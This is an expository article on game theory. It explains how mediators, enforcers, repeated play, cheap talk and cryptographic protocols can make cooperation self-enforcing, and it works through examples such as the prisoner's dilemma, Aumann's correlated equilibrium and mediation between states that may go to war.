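# Mediators and enforcers of cooperation: what they can make self-enforcing among self-interested agents

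## Games, self-enforcing outcomes and the powers a mediator can have

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Much of it concerns failures of cooperation, where everyone could do better but nobody has a reason to change course alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives two examples. A driver in heavy traffic would gladly make room for a car that needs to cross several lanes, but only if that car won't stay in the driver's lane. Countries gain from agreements to share medical supplies in a pandemic, but each comes under great pressure to renege once the pandemic arrives.

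A third party can often help players cooperate, as a mediator or as an enforcer. A mediator, as used here, helps players coordinate by advising them, acting for them or promising them payments, and leaves them free to decline. An enforcer can impose a loss on someone who breaks an arrangement. Neither can make every arrangement last. An outcome lasts without further help only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no player gains by departing from it, given how the other players and the mediator or enforcer would respond. Which outcomes are self-enforcing depends on the game and on the third party's powers.

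### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes the result of a combination of actions. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
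|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither player cooperates, each gets 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

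The numbers in the table stand for everything that motivates a player, including kindness. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) explains this in a footnote to the table. If the numbers were sums of money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other's income. But two people who care enough about each other would have different numbers in their table, so they would be playing a different game.

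Most games have no dominant actions. The usual tool for these games is the Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of action for each player such that no one gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this game because in each of the other three cells, a cooperating player could gain 1 by defecting.

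Tennenholtz points out in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that a Nash equilibrium protects a player against regret only if everyone else sticks to the plan, and that it ignores joint changes of plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection is an equilibrium even though both players would gain by switching together.

A game can also have several equilibria. The Academy gives an example in which two countries each choose war or peace. Each gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war, while a lone attacker gets 3 and its victim 0. Mutual peace and mutual war are both Nash equilibria, because neither country gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but each would rather fight than be a victim. Suspicion alone can therefore lead to war. Thomas Schelling, the economist who analysed such cases around 1960, thought peace was the more plausible result between players with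 no doubts about each other, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could be contagious enough to destroy that peace. A mediator could help in this game just by making both sides expect peace. This would not work in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is best whatever a player expects the other to do.

### Feasible and guaranteed payoffs

A mediator or enforcer can only achieve payoffs that are feasible. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it through some combination of actions, or by mixing combinations through a lottery or by taking turns. For instance, if the two players of the prisoner's dilemma take turns being the lone defector, each averages 1.5. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (2, 2), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3).

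A player would reject some of these pairs. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others act to hurt them. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because defecting brings at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold the player to 1 by defecting. Sometimes a player has to randomise to secure the guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, any fixed choice can lose every time, but choosing each option with equal probability secures an average of 0.

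With three or more players, though not with two, opponents who can secretly coordinate their random choices may be able to push a player's payoff lower than opponents who randomise separately. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that an intermediary can supply this coordination, while the usual theory of repeated games assumes that punishers lack it.

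The feasible pairs that give each player at least 1 form a smaller four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1). The players reach (1, 2.5) by cooperating together half the time and letting the second player exploit the first the other half. The first player then averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which is no better than permanent mutual defection. A player who would average less than this has no reason to stay in the arrangement.

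### Repetition and the folk theorem

The oldest way out of the prisoner's dilemma is repeated play, which needs no third party. If the same players keep meeting, each can answer a defection today with defections later. Schelling wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties recognise that cheating now would lose them future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. He added that people without future dealings can create the same incentive by dividing one large bargain into small consecutive parts. The Academy's survey mentions similar behaviour in the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to produce, and a mating pair takes turns laying a few at a time, so that neither partner can collect the whole benefit and leave.

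The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists believed it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. Robert Aumann stated it precisely and generally in 1959. The version with impatient players uses a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. Economists usually multiply the discounted total by (1 − δ), so that a steady payoff of 2 per round counts as 2.

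The theorem applies to any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the guaranteed payoff. If δ is close enough to 1, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly these average payoffs. The players must observe each other's past actions, and there must be no last round that they know in advance. To reach the payoffs exactly, they may also need a public lottery to select which combination of actions they play next. Without one, they can come close by rotating among combinations.

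How patient is patient enough? In the prisoner's dilemma the calculation is short. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating averages 2. A player who defects gets 3 in this round, which carries weight (1 − δ), and 1 in every later round, which together carry weight δ. Defecting does not pay if

3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

that is, if 3 − 2δ ≤ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8 the defector averages only 1.4 and regrets it. At δ = 0.4 the defector averages 2.2 and cooperation collapses.

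Less equal arrangements require more patience, because a player who gets little from an arrangement has little to lose by breaking it. Suppose a public lottery before each round determines whether both players should cooperate or the second player may defect, and the first player averages v as a result. Whenever the first player is supposed to cooperate, defecting would gain 1 immediately and lose v − 1 in every later round. The later losses offset the gain only if δ ≥ 1/v. This threshold is 1/2 for v = 2, as before, but rises to 2/3 for v = 1.5 and about 0.91 for v = 1.1.

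*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma whose patience threshold is also exactly 1/2. Below it, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. At 1/2, there are many other equilibria, including permanent cooperation.

So far, the threat of punishment has been self-enforcing, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping. In other games, punishing someone hurts the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin describe one in which a punisher has to accept −2 per round to hold the victim to 0. One might threaten a reluctant punisher with a longer punishment, and whoever must inflict that one with a longer punishment still. With discounting, this fails because losses in the distant future weigh too little to keep making the threats worse. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two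 players is for both to punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, then return to cooperation. If either player shirks, the count starts again, so going through with the punishment is the quickest way to end it.

With three or more players that trick may be impossible, and the punishers need a reward afterwards. Rewarding them works only if the game allows players' payoffs to move separately, a condition known as full dimensionality. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can lower one player's payoff without lowering everyone's. No equilibrium with credible threats gives any of them less than 1/4, even though two players acting together could hold the third to 0.

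Whether the players know which round is last also matters. If both know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. They will then defect in round 99 for the same reason, and so on back to the first round. With a known last round, the only equilibrium is therefore defection throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that players do cooperate when there are many rounds. One explanation they describe is that if each player sees even a small chance that the other is the type who cooperates until betrayed, both can gain by acting like that type until near the end.

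### Stable is not the same as likely

The folk theorem describes which outcomes can be stable, but it does not predict which one will occur. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for every value of δ. When players are patient, a great many patterns between mutual defection and mutual cooperation are also equilibria, and some of them are quite unfair.

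A particular mix of language models can fall well short of full cooperation even when full cooperation is stable. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models released in 2024 and 2025 play four games of this type against one another, including the standard prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, which is more than enough to sustain full cooperation. On a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate, the models averaged 0.59. In a simulated population where better-scoring models displaced the others, the average rose to 0.99.

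The theory is more reliable about what makes cooperation harder. The Academy lists large numbers of players, infrequent meetings, a high chance that the relationship will end for outside reasons, and delay in observing what others did. Its worked example is a cartel of n identical firms that share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, so the cartel holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

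A third party could help with each of these difficulties. If players rarely meet the same partner twice, it could keep records. If they cannot settle on one equilibrium among many, it could recommend one. If they will meet only once, a mediator might replace the prospect of future play with something else. The discussion of the mediator that plays for those who sign up includes a counterpart of the folk theorem for one-shot games with commitments.

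### Writing the rules and joining a game

Economists have a well-developed theory of how to arrange incentives, called mechanism design. Its classical form gives the designer more control than most mediators have, because the designer writes the rules from scratch. Formally, a mechanism is a list of the actions open to each participant, together with a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. The designer chooses both, looks for the equilibria, and adjusts the rules until the equilibria are satisfactory.

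In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer could easily secure cooperation by deleting the action "defect" or by imposing a fine of more than 1 for defecting. With a fine of 2, for example, a lone defector gets 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating, and cooperation becomes the dominant action.

Leonid Hurwicz, one of the founders of the field, argued in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself only if players confine themselves to the legal strategies, the ones the designer has listed, and some machinery actually produces the outcomes that the rules prescribe. He was disputing the claim, sometimes made by economists, that Nash equilibria need no enforcement because by definition nobody gains by departing from them. What he called the "true game" includes illegal strategies as well as legal ones, and an equilibrium of the legal game may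 not be an equilibrium of the true game. For example, suppose residents state what a public park is worth to them and pay accordingly. A clever design can remove the gain from understating that value, but it does not by itself stop a resident from stating a figure and then not paying.

Hurwicz's point applies to every claim that an outcome is self-enforcing. Such a claim is relative to a list of available actions, and it may fail if the list leaves any out.

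When a mediator joins an existing game, the players keep all their original actions, so the mediator must take those actions into account. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives perhaps the clearest description of this position. Its "interested party" cannot design a new game, prohibit any strategy, force anyone to behave in a particular way or make anyone pay. Its only asset is that people believe its promises, which lets it offer payments that depend on what the players do. A network manager who cannot rewrite the communication protocol is in this situation, as is a broker who cannot change the auctioneer's rules. Tewolde and colleagues also let players act as they would have in the original game, but they are stricter in one respect, because the arrangements they test may not bring in any value from outside.

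So the mediator, unlike the designer, needs each player to prefer going along even though "defect" is still available and still worth an extra 1.

### Five powers and three limits

Third parties differ in how they can meet that test. Some have only one of the powers below, while a court or a platform may have several.

| Power | What the third party does | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends an action to each player | Each player wants to follow the advice after hearing it |
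| Act for others | Chooses actions for those who sign up | Signing up is at least as good as staying out |
| Punish | Imposes a loss on a player who breaks the arrangement, or organises others to do so | Someone detects the breach and is willing to act on it |
| Pay | Promises rewards for particular actions | The players believe the promise, and the payer can see what they did |
| Record | Keeps and reports the history of past dealings | Later partners consult the record and treat people accordingly |

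The outcomes an intermediary can sustain depend heavily on its powers. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, advice to cooperate is useless, because a player who hears it still does better by defecting. A credible penalty of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg rank some of these powers by the outcomes they can sustain. An intermediary that only recommends can sustain the fewest. One that acts for the players, but cannot retaliate against those who opt out, can sustain all of these and often more. One that can turn all the remaining players against anyone who leaves can sustain the most, namely any joint plan that gives each player at least the guaranteed payoff. This is essentially the floor from the folk theorem, but the players may play the game only once, and the intermediary's power to punish takes the place of future rounds.

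Information is one of three limits on all of these powers. The payer in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model must observe the players' actions, but cannot see any coin toss a player used to choose one. Records can also be late or wrong. Hurwicz mentions a deeper difficulty in some economies, including those with pollution. When participants initially know only their own circumstances, guaranteeing an efficient result may require them to exchange messages too complex for any finite scheme, even if everyone is truthful and obeys every rule.

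The enforcer's own motives also limit enforcement. A judge or inspector is another player with their own payoffs, and may prefer to take a bribe or avoid the work of punishing. An analysis that assumes a diligent enforcer leaves out part of the game, and the enforcer may need an incentive to punish.

The last limit is cost. Hurwicz said that where implementation is too expensive, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia." He used "implementation" more broadly than many of his colleagues, to include the money and information needed to run an institution and the legislation that authorises it. His example was a social security system, which needs agencies to check who is entitled to payments and to collect the funds, in addition to any punishment of cheats.

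## A mediator that can only recommend: Aumann's example

A mediator that can only give advice cannot reward players who follow it or punish those who don't. In 1974 Robert Aumann showed that such a mediator can still raise the players' total payoff above that of every Nash equilibrium. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) uses a version of his example that is a form of the game of Chicken, in which each of two players chooses whether to dare or to yield.

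| | Column player yields | Column player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other yields, for a total payoff of 6. In the third each player tosses their own coin, and the total averages only 5, since a quarter of the time both dare and get nothing. Mutual yielding would total 8, but it isn't self-enforcing because either player could gain 1 by daring. Tossing a coin in public to settle who dares would be fairer, at 3 each on average, but the total would still be 6.

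### Checking that the players obey

A mediator can do better by drawing one of the three cells other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and privately recommending to each player that player's action in the cell. Both players know the odds.

If the row player hears "dare", the column player yields in the only cell that fits this advice, so daring brings 5 and yielding would bring 4. If the row player hears "yield", two equally likely cells fit, so the column player will yield or dare with probability 1/2 each. Yielding then brings an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and daring also brings (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the row player gains nothing by disobeying. The column player faces the same choices. Each player averages (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 10/3, for a total of 20/3, or about 6.67.

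The mediator has to advise each player privately, because a player told to yield does so only because the other may have been told to dare. If the mediator announced the whole cell, a player who learned that both were supposed to yield would dare instead.

No other advice gives a higher total in this game. Let p be the probability that the mediator recommends mutual yielding, and q the probability of each of the two outcomes in which only one player dares. A player who is advised to yield but dares gains 1 if the other yields and loses 1 if the other dares, so the player obeys only if p is no larger than q. The total is 8 with probability p and 6 otherwise, so it rises with p. Since p + 2q = 1, p can be at most 1/3. When p is 1/3, a player advised to yield is indifferent between yielding and daring. Lowering p to 0.32 makes obeying strictly better and still gives a total of 6.64.

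Players may also obey bad advice. Suppose the mediator's lottery includes mutual daring instead of mutual yielding, with the same odds. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other will be told to dare, and gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. A player who hears "dare" averages 2.5 either way. Neither gains by disobeying, and when both obey, their total payoff averages 4, which is less than in any Nash equilibrium. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites a proof that in larger games a badly designed mediator can do unlimited damage of this kind.

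### The general definition

Aumann called a pattern of recommendations that every player wants to follow a correlated equilibrium. Formally, it is a probability distribution μ over combinations of actions such that

Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every player, every action a that the mediator might recommend to that player, and every alternative a′. Here b stands for the actions of all the other players, u is the player's payoff, and the sum runs over every possible b. For a row player who hears "yield" and considers daring, the sum is 1/3 × (4 − 5) + 1/3 × (1 − 0) = 0. For one who hears "dare" and considers yielding, it is 1/3 × (5 − 4) = 1/3.

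The inequality compares obeying with disobeying after the player has heard the advice. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion that matters for intermediaries with more power, players decide whether to obey before they hear it. The inequality also assumes that the players have no private information, unlike the two sides in the discussion of mediation before a possible war.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent, so the best advice is never worse than the best Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibria can be very hard to find, but linear programming can find the best μ because the inequalities are linear in the probabilities.

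### How much advice can add

Ashlagi and colleagues propose two ratios for games without negative payoffs. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in a Nash equilibrium. In Aumann's example it is (20/3)/6 = 10/9. The enforcement value is the highest total that anyone could dictate divided by the highest total in a correlated equilibrium. In the example it is 8/(20/3) = 6/5. Advice raises the highest total by 11% over what the players could reach alone, and the power to give orders would raise it by another 20%.

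In games with two players and two actions each, the mediation value is at most 4/3. Replacing the 5s in the example with a large number x and the 4s with x − 1 brings the value close to this limit. The best Nash total is then x + 1, and the same three-cell lottery gives an expected total of 4x/3, so the ratio approaches 4/3 as x grows.

If one of the two players has a third action, or a third player joins, the mediation value has no upper bound. Mitsche and colleagues show how advice can become so valuable, using a model in which each member of a very large population decides whether to go to a bar. Staying at home costs 1. In one case, going costs 2.01 if the bar is empty, nothing if 99% of people go, and 1 if everyone goes. The average cost in any Nash equilibrium is at least 1, because whenever going costs less than staying at home, the people at home want to go too.

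The mediator advises everyone to stay at home about one night in a hundred. On the other nights it picks 99% of the population at random and advises them to go. People told to stay know only that the bar is about equally likely to be empty or ideally full, so their expected cost of going is 1, the same as staying. The average cost falls about fiftyfold, from 1 to about 0.02, and this factor grows without limit as the ideal crowd approaches 100% of the population.

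This case was built to favour advice, but Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) prove a general result in *Extreme Equilibria*. In almost all games, if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. Part of the argument is that, with n players and two actions each, the definition of correlated equilibrium imposes at most 2n inequalities, so the best advice for a typical goal needs at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. A Nash equilibrium in which everyone randomises uses all 2ⁿ combinations, which for three players is 8, one more than the best advice can need. The better outcome may sometimes be another Nash equilibrium with less randomness, which the players could reach without private advice.

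In other games, advice adds little or nothing. Rudov and colleagues list several models of competition between firms that have only one correlated equilibrium, which must then be the Nash equilibrium. Mitsche and colleagues report that in congestion games, where players choose among shared facilities such as roads, the mediation value is at most 1.015 when costs are linear.

Advice can also achieve everything that orders could. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example with six players and two identical facilities, where each user of a facility gets 1.5, 1, 4, 4.5, 4.5 or 3 as the number of users rises from one to six. The highest possible total is 24, with five players at one facility and one at the other. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since the lone player gets 1.5 and could get 3 by joining the rest. But suppose a mediator picks the lone player and the facility at random and tells each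 player only which facility to use. Each player then has a 5/6 chance of being in the group of five. Following the advice yields 4 on average and switching yields about 1.3, so every player does better by following it.

### Why advice fails against a dominant action

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, so the sum in the definition is minus the probability that the mediator advises that player to cooperate. The definition doesn't allow a negative sum, so this probability must be zero, even if the advice is private.

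The only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives a total payoff of 2 when 4 is possible, so the mediation value is 1 and the enforcement value is 2. If mutual cooperation instead brings x each and a lone defector gets x + 1, defection is still dominant and the enforcement value is x, which can be arbitrarily large. Ashlagi and colleagues use a family of prisoner's dilemmas to prove that the enforcement value is unbounded even in two-by-two games. They show that this is also true of three-player games where nobody has a dominant action.

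A mediator that also controls the order of moves can achieve more. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012) gives an example in which two prisoners hire a lawyer to schedule their separate meetings with the prosecutor in random order and attend both. The lawyer advises each prisoner to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and otherwise to confess. A prisoner who is told to stay silent doesn't know who is going first. Confessing anyway yields 1 if the prisoner is first, since the other will then confess too, and 3 if second, for an average of 2. Silence also yields 2, so cooperation is just sustainable with the standard payoffs, but it would fail if a lone defector got any more than 3. The plan requires the lawyer to arrange and observe the moves as well as give advice.

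### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players without a mediator they trust can try to produce the same recommendations by talking among themselves before they play. Game theorists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to an action.

Two players who only talk cannot reproduce Aumann's lottery. Both have heard the whole conversation, so whatever they do next must be a Nash equilibrium. Talking can help them choose among Nash equilibria, as the public coin toss does, but in Aumann's example the total stays at 6. The mathematician Imre Bárány proved this limit for two players, and also proved that four or more can always replace the mediator. Even in a two-player game, two outsiders can help the players hide information from each other.

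The number needed depends on how many players might cheat together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an equilibrium k-resilient if no member of any group of up to k players can gain by deviating together. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. Talk can safely replace the mediator only if the mediator's plan is k-resilient.

Their method relies on secret sharing. The players split the data for the mediator's lottery into shares, so that k players together learn nothing from their shares but a larger group can reconstruct the data. They run the lottery on the shares and then send each player what is needed to read that player's own recommendation. If there are more than 3k players, the honest players' shares are enough to correct any false ones, so lying achieves nothing. With more than 2k, the players can still detect a lie, but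 they need a punishment to deter it, meaning a plan that, if all the others carry it out, leaves everyone worse off than the equilibrium would, whatever the k deviators do.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, prove that these numbers are the lowest that work for every game, though fewer players may be enough in a particular game.

| Players who might deviate together | Players needed without a punishment | Players needed with a punishment |
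|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

Relying on a punishment also requires that the players know one another's payoffs and set no maximum length for the conversation. With a fixed limit, the threat of punishment stops working at some point before the end. An earlier protocol for three players had such a limit, and Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that it cannot work in general. Even more players are needed if some may be saboteurs, whose payoffs nobody knows. With one possible self-interested deviator and one possible saboteur, there must be at least seven players, or six with a punishment.

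As in repeated games, the threats should also be credible. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that more than 3k players can replace the mediator when everyone must act rationally even after a deviation. Delays are another difficulty, because a player waiting for a message can't tell whether it is late or was never sent. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, find that more than 4k players are then enough, or more than 3k if they can leave instructions to punish if the conversation never finishes.

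Two players can replace the mediator if they use encryption that neither has the computing power to break. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, give a protocol for games like Aumann's. One player, the sender, shuffles the three pairs of recommendations, encrypts each entry and sends the list. The other, the chooser, picks a pair, disguises both entries so that the sender can't recognise them, adds a secret number to one, and returns them. The sender decrypts both but can read only the one without the added number. The sender then returns the other decrypted entry, and the chooser subtracts the number to read it. At each step, both players also prove that they have followed the rules, without revealing their secrets.

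One player may still learn the advice first, dislike it and break off. Dodis and colleagues have the other player respond by holding the quitter to the guaranteed payoff, but this may hurt the punisher too, so the threat may be empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that two players can avoid empty threats exactly when no recommendation leaves a player expecting less than in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The other player can then credibly threaten to play that equilibrium. Aumann's example meets this condition, since a player expects 2.5 after hearing "yield" and 5 after hearing "dare", while the worst Nash equilibrium brings 1. Some larger games do not meet it, including ones where both players would prefer the mediator's plan to any Nash equilibrium.

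Players who talk among themselves still have to trust something. They need channels that nobody can intercept, or encryption, and in some cases a trusted system for checking whose encryption key is whose. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern concede that this moves the trust elsewhere, but think people may find such a system easier to trust than an intermediary.

Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, avoid the need for private advice by having both players leave a deposit with a program on a blockchain. The program publishes the whole recommendation. After the game, each player reports whether the other complied, and the program destroys the deposit of any player accused of not complying. In Aumann's example, with deposits of 2, the program could recommend that both players yield every time, for the full total of 8, because a player who dared would gain 1 but lose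 the deposit of 2. This program can punish players as well as advise them.

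## A mediator between two sides that may go to war

The players in Aumann's example know each other's payoffs, but two states in a dispute often do not, because each knows its own military strength better than its opponent's. A mediator without an intelligence service has to get this information from the two sides, and either may lie.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites a database in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 on. In the paper's model, a mediator with no money, no private information and no power to enforce anything can prevent war as often as an arbitrator whose rulings bind both sides, provided the sides are free to refuse arbitration.

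### Why a weak side claims to be strong

Two sides dispute a prize. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it, which destroys part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength, but both know the probability that a side is strong. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), uses a prize of 100, of which 70 is left after a war. A strong side fighting a weak one gets all 70, and sides of equal strength get 35 each. Each side is strong with probability 1/2, independently of the other.

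| Payoff from war | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak side** | 35 | 0 |
| **Strong side** | 70 | 35 |

A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from war, so it refuses an equal split. If a third party always proposed 50 each, only two weak sides would agree, and there would be peace a quarter of the time.

If the mediator asked both sides how strong they are, then gave equals 50 each and a strong side 70 against a weak one, weak sides would lie. An honest weak side would get 50 against a weak opponent and 30 against a strong one, for an average of 40. By claiming to be strong, it would get 70 or 50, for an average of 60.

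A risk of war can deter this lie, because a bluffer gets nothing from war against a strong opponent. Suppose the two sides announce their strength to each other and, if both claim to be strong, a public lottery lets the talks continue with probability x. A bluffer then averages (70 + 50x)/2, which is no more than 40 only if x is at most 1/5. So when both sides are strong, the talks must collapse at least four times out of five. Both are strong a quarter of the time, so peace holds with probability at most 1 − 1/4 × 4/5 = 80%.

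### What the mediator hides

A mediator can do better by hearing each side in private and then following a plan that both sides know.

| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side with probability 5/8, and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

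If both sides report honestly and accept every proposal, war breaks out only when both are strong and the mediator quits. The probability of peace is 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 87.5%.

No side would gain by rejecting these offers and going to war. A weak side offered 50 would get at most 35 from war. A weak side offered 30 knows that its opponent is strong, so war would bring it 0. A strong side offered 70 knows that its opponent is weak, so war would also bring it 70.

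The difficult case is a strong side that is offered 50. The probability that this offer is made and the opponent is weak is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the probability that it is made and the opponent is strong is 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. The odds that the opponent is weak are therefore 3 to 4, and war brings an average of (3 × 70 + 4 × 35)/7 = 50, so the strong side gains nothing by refusing. If it knew that the opponent was weak, it would fight, because war would then bring 70.

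Neither side can gain by lying about its strength, either. A weak side that admits its weakness gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it pretends to be strong, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent and 25 against a strong one, which is also 43.75 overall. A strong side averages 52.5 by being honest. If it pretends to be weak, its best option is to reject any offer and fight, which also yields an average of 52.5.

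Confidentiality helps because a weak side loses less by admitting it is weak. In open talks, it always ends up with 30 against a strong opponent, but the mediator sometimes gets it 50. A weak side also gains less by bluffing, since claiming to be strong no longer always gets it 70 from a weak opponent. The mediator can therefore deter bluffing with less war, and can prevent war in half of the meetings between strong sides instead of a fifth.

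### Why an arbitrator does no better

Now suppose an arbitrator hears both sides in private and can impose a settlement if both agree to take part. If either refuses, they fight. The best plan gives evenly matched sides 50 each and a strong side 62.5 against a weak one, but it still lets two strong sides fight half the time. Peace holds with probability 87.5%, the same as with the mediator.

A mediator could not propose 62.5, because the strong side would infer that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. So the mediator replaces 62.5 with a lottery between 70 and 50 that has the same average, 5/8 × 70 + 3/8 × 50 = 62.5. The strong side accepts 50 because two strong sides may get the same proposal, so it can't infer that its opponent is weak.

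Hörner and colleagues show that the two plans always match in this way, so it is not a coincidence that the strong side is just willing to accept 50. The arbitrator has to give a strong side 52.5 on average, or it would refuse to take part, and the best plan gives it exactly that. The strong side also averages 52.5 under the mediator's plan, the same as it would get by fighting in every case. When the mediator quits, there is a war anyway. When the offer is 70, accepting and fighting have the same payoff. Since the overall averages are also equal, accepting and fighting must be equally good when the offer is 50.

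The mediator cannot do better than the arbitrator either, because an arbitrator could impose any settlement that both sides would accept voluntarily. An arbitrator would do better than the mediator only if it could force both sides to take part, because it could then prevent every war by imposing a 50–50 split each time.

With these war payoffs, a mediator improves on direct talks only when the probability that a side is strong is between 0.4 and about 0.57. Above that range, strong sides are wary enough of each other to accept an equal split without talks. Below it, a strong side offered 50 would refuse because its opponent is too likely to be weak, even if the mediator hides the opponent's strength. If the probability is 1/3, the mediator's best plan is to quit whenever both sides claim to be strong, and to propose 70–30 to unequal sides three times out of four. Peace then holds 78% of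 the time, and open talks with a public lottery could do as well. Peace is less likely than when half of all sides are strong, because a bluffer is more likely to meet a weak opponent and the mediator must quit more often to deter bluffing.

When war would leave less than two-thirds of the prize, the mediator has a second use for secrecy. A strong side may then be tempted to pretend to be weak, planning to take the small share if its opponent is strong and attack if its opponent is weak. The mediator can discourage this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak sides, so that a side offered the small share can no longer be sure its opponent is strong.

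Hörner and colleagues compare the mediator with simple talks in which both sides speak at the same time. Longer conversations might do better in principle, but none of the richer forms they tried did as well as the mediator.

### What the result depends on

The mediator must be willing to walk away after two honest claims of strength, even if it wants peace and both sides would prefer a 50–50 split to the 35 each expects from war. If the mediator always found a peaceful split, reports would affect only the shares. Weak sides would make whichever report brought the larger share, so a strong side could not average more than a weak one. A strong side would then get at most 50 on average and would prefer to fight, since it expects 52.5 from war.

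Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting is no more effective than direct talks. An arbitrator who cannot make this commitment is of no use, because the sides would never agree to take part. Casella and colleagues think professional mediators can make the commitment, since they have long-term reputations to protect.

The mediator must also keep each side's report secret, because passing on everything would only reproduce the open talks. Diplomats often meet the sides separately, a practice called shuttle diplomacy that Henry Kissinger popularized in the Middle East in the early 1970s.

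Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the states keep secret. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, find that when states are unsure of each other's costs of fighting or resolve, a mediator who knows only what the states disclose adds nothing to direct talks. In a version of their example with a prize of 100, the first country would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost of 10, so war brings it 40 − 10 = 30 on average. The second country's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 50. The first country can demand 50, which the second will always accept, or 90, which the second will accept only if its cost is 50. Demanding 90 brings the first country an average of (90 + 30)/2 = 60, so it makes that demand and accepts a one-half chance of war.

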